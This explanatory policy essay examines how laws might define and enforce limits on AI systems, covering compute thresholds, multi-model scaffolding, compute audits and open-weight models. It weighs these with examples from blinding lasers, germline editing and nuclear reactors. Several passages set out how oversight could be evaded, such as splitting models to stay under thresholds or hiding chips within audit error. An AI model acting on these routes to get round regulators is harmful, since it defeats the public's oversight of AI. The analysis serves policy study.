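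In November 2026, California's government published recommendations that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Read literally, that definition would exclude a system that received even one human suggestion. A limit on the share of the work that AI does would be harder to avoid. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing that share, along with how well people oversee agents' actions and how companies divide their computing power. A cap could use the same figures, though companies would then have a reason to overstate how much of the work people did.

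### Counting training compute

Most existing laws set their thresholds by training compute, because a company knows the figure before it releases a model and an inspector can check it against records. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers foundation models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Some of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it. Crossing either threshold means that a company has to do things like assess risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't trigger a ban.

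Each of the laboratory's ten models crosses the EU's threshold but not California's. Training all ten took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice California's threshold, so a law that applied that threshold to the total would cover the laboratory.

Adding them up is not as simple as it sounds. Suppose the ten specialists all began as copies of one base model that took 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and each then needed another 10²⁴ to learn its specialism. Each specialist still counts as 2 × 10²⁵, and the ten still seem to total 2 × 10²⁶. But the company trained the base only once, so it actually used

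1.9 × 10²⁵ + 10 × 10²⁴ = 2.9 × 10²⁵

operations, about a seventh of the apparent total. A law would have to specify that shared training counts once, and then this laboratory would be below 10²⁶ again, with exactly the same abilities.

The law would also have to decide whose models count. A shop might have an assistant that can call any of ten public models, each from a different supplier. The compute used to train them also totals 2 × 10²⁶ operations, although the shop trained none of them and might use the assistant only to answer questions about opening hours. Adding up compute makes sense when one developer trained all the models, but for a system assembled from other people's models, the total would mostly reflect the number of suppliers.

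California's threshold may also miss some very capable single models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there thought the strongest models had probably used more. If any did, SB 53 would still cover Anthropic as a company, but the duty to publish a report when releasing a frontier model might not apply to the models below the threshold.

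David Sacks has the opposite complaint about a bill drafted by Anthropic that would use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He predicts that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, and worries about costs for smaller developers. Kaplan's figure weakens the first point, since most of 2026's Claude models were less than ten times above the threshold or possibly below it. The worry about smaller developers is still reasonable.

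Both complaints are likely to get stronger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2029. A model trained that way will fall below a threshold of 10²⁶, and lowering the threshold enough to cover it will also cover many models that are far from the frontier by then. SB 53 allows for some adjustment. According to the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the department must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, starting by 1 January 2027.

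### Loss, company size and expected harm

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*. This measures how well a model predicts text before the second stage of training, which teaches it things like writing code and being helpful. For a text of *N* tokens,

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave it a probability of one fifth would have a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6. Loss is a better guide than compute in one respect, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train an equally good predictor gets the same loss.

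Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks limits based on it would need other safeguards. For example, loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage. As with compute, a better orchestrator would not change any of the ten figures, which is the more serious gap in the laboratory's case.

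If a rule applies to companies based on their size, a large company could not escape it by splitting one model into ten. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists measures of scale such as a valuation above $10 billion, AI research spending above $500 million a year and more than 500 AI staff, alongside training compute above 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislative Analyst's Office explains that the company must also control systems that pass a capability threshold set by a new commission. A rule based on company size would still miss a small company with a dangerous system.

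A law can also restrict systems by the harm they could cause instead of by their design. A leaked draft of Anthropic's bill would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This approach comes closest to what people care about, and in principle it would apply equally well to one model or a thousand. But somebody has to estimate the harm beforehand, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for a system whose danger comes from how its parts interact.

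### What a government could still control

Even a perfect definition would be of little use if nobody could find the systems it covered. Scaffolding is the hardest part to police because it is ordinary software. A competent programmer can write a simple orchestrator in an afternoon, and inspectors won't find it on a private computer. Enforcement therefore has to rely on what scaffolding needs: models, computers to run them on, and sometimes money.

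The companies with the strongest models can refuse to serve a forbidden system, but such a system could soon use an open-weight model instead. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model and was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report with a similar estimate.

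These lags are in test scores, and the measured gap changes over time. In October, Kimi scored 55 on another index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By December it trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released. Even so, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

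Refusing access would therefore delay a design that needs today's best public models by roughly two to six months, which is useful if people use the time to prepare but is not a ban. A government could try to stop companies from publishing weights, and the Trump administration considered limits in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, is hostile to such limits and describes an open letter against them from much of the AI industry, which OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign initially. Limits could not recall the copies people already have, and an American law would not bind Moonshot in China. A developer can make open weights less dangerous before publishing them, as Moonshot did when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. But others can retrain the model, so it is unclear how long such a reduction would last.

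The best open models are still very large, which makes hosting a possible point of control. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so just loading them requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most criminals don't own this equipment and would have to rent it or pay a hosting company for access to a copy it already runs. Either way, a business could ask who the customer is.

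A hosting company would find it much harder to tell what a customer is building. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A forbidden team of agents that used a billion tokens a day would account for 0.0025% of that, and each request could look like ordinary programming. The scaffolding that connects the requests would be on the customer's own computer. Hosts could require identification from heavy users and share warnings about suspicious ones, but these measures would not affect smaller models, which run on a single machine. Payment companies could also refuse agents without an identifier, but this would hinder only agents that buy things rather than steal them.

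Controls on training are more promising for large companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing, recording each job's chip-hours, model, user and purpose, such as research or serving customers. If a company agreed to slow down, its logs might show capabilities research falling from 66% of its computing to 20%. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

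An audit error of six per cent could hide a lot of computing power at a very large company. A company with 500,000 chips, for example, could hide 30,000 of them. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the hidden chips could train one of the laboratory's specialists in about 19 days, or a 10²⁶-operation model in a little over three months. The audit would still be worthwhile, because the company could hide only a small research programme and would have to keep its staff quiet about it.

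Computing outside the audited companies is a harder problem. backslashN points out that some proposed international agreements depend on governments being able to watch every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, many more clusters are big enough. Ten thousand of the chips above would take about ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations, but 58 days to train one specialist. Companies also run many experiments before they know what to train, and a newcomer would have to repeat them or learn the results from somebody else, which weakens this objection. But a government would still have to monitor smaller clusters each year to catch the same abilities.

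California's recommendations also include the power to order an emergency shutdown, but such an order could not reach every copy of a published model.

### Bans on designs in other fields

In 1995, countries negotiating under the United Nations agreed to ban laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the US military cancelled one of its laser programmes around the same time. More than 100 countries have since joined the ban, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely.

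The ban on blinding laser weapons has held without inspections, although it has a broad exception for lasers that blind people by accident. Armies gave up very little, because they could keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs and already had more reliable ways to disable an enemy. The treaty also came before any army depended on the weapon. An AI ban would have neither advantage if it covered systems that automate research, because companies already use these and think their future depends on them. The treaty covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people, and similar wording for AI would miss harmful behaviour that nobody intended, which is much of what people fear from AI systems with many parts.

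*Germline editing*, which changes the genes a child will pass on, is a closer parallel to open-weight models because the tools are cheap and widely available. Most countries with a policy on the subject prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Chinese guidelines forbade this, but he used forged ethics documents, and the authorities did not stop him in time. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

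The ban on editing the genes of human embryos failed to prevent the first case, but few imitators followed. Breaking it requires a fertility clinic, willing parents and nine months, and the child's genes are lasting evidence. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can also usually screen embryos instead. By contrast, somebody can assemble a forbidden AI system from public parts in a day and then delete the evidence.

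Nuclear reactors are the closest comparison for the problem of interacting parts. In most power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. If the water boils away, the reaction weakens. In the Soviet RBMK design, graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water's main effect on them was to absorb some. Boiling removed the absorber but left the graphite, so the reaction could speed up, boil more water and speed up again. This contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. Fuel, water and graphite are ordinary reactor materials, and an inspector who tested them separately would not have found the flaw.

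American nuclear regulators had dealt with this kind of danger years earlier. Their rules require that a reactor's immediate natural response to a rapid increase in the reaction tend to counteract it, rather than listing forbidden combinations of materials. Engineers can calculate and measure this response for a complete reactor, and nobody can secretly build a power station or easily buy the fuel for one. So a government can define and enforce a ban based on a property of the whole system if it can measure that property and inspect the builders.

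Even so, RBMK reactors stayed in use after Chernobyl. Whole regions needed their electricity, so operators changed the fuel and added absorbers instead of shutting them down. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000, and Russia was still operating others in the 2020s. Canada licenses a different design in which boiling also strengthens the reaction, and relies on a slower response and two independent shutdown systems to keep it safe. Regulators have more often required builders to compensate for a dangerous feature than banned it.

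Companies that train the strongest AI models resemble reactor operators in some ways, since there are few of them and they need enormous buildings and a lot of power. But regulators don't yet have a suitable measurement for AI. The tests described earlier, which compare a model's safety when it works alone and in a team, are a start, but their results varied too much between tasks for regulators to set a limit with them yet.

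### Weak systems beside audited strong ones

If enforcement works mainly on the largest companies, weaker systems will go largely unchecked. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas asked how much this would matter if developers built the strongest systems in a way that allowed good auditing.

There is a good argument that it would matter fairly little if weak systems went unaudited. The owners of audited systems would have better tools, so they could find security flaws before attackers did and recognise frauds that fooled people. Customers would also prefer the stronger systems for important work, leaving the weak ones with less to control. And a government with a limited number of inspectors would do better to spend their time on the systems that could cause the largest disasters.

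The argument depends on defenders using their advantage quickly. Suppose a leading model can find a kind of software flaw, and an open model can do the same 93 days later. A bank that repairs its systems within a month is safe, but a hospital that takes six months is exposed for about three months. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour this kind of defence, admit that governments have done too little to help organisations like the hospital.

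The total risk also depends on how many systems there are. If 100 audited systems each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a year, they would have about one failure a century between them. A million weaker, unaudited systems, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, would have about ten a year. The weaker systems would be the larger problem unless their failures did less than a thousandth as much damage on average. These figures are invented and assume that failures are independent, but weak systems that run on the same open model could all fail at once.

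Some harms also don't depend on who has the best AI. The pricing programs that learned to keep petrol prices high were far simpler than any language model, and a highly capable, audited system elsewhere in the economy would not have lowered those prices. If a weak model were good enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, a stronger model could help doctors respond, but people would already be ill. California's legislature warned in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might then need further legislation.

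Which systems count as "weak" also changes over time, and the label can be misleading for a component of a larger system. A model that is weak today may be as capable as last year's best, and a few hundred copies working together may do things that no auditor saw one copy do. Weak systems therefore seem safe to ignore only while they act separately, and only for harms that defenders can prevent in time.

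Audits of the strongest models could still help with the rest by giving a warning. If auditors find that a leading model has acquired a dangerous ability, then at the present pace anybody may be able to download a similar model a few months later. Hospitals, water companies and laboratories that make DNA to order need to know what to prepare for, and they lose that time if the company and the regulator keep the result to themselves. But a warning that is too detailed would also show attackers what to look for.
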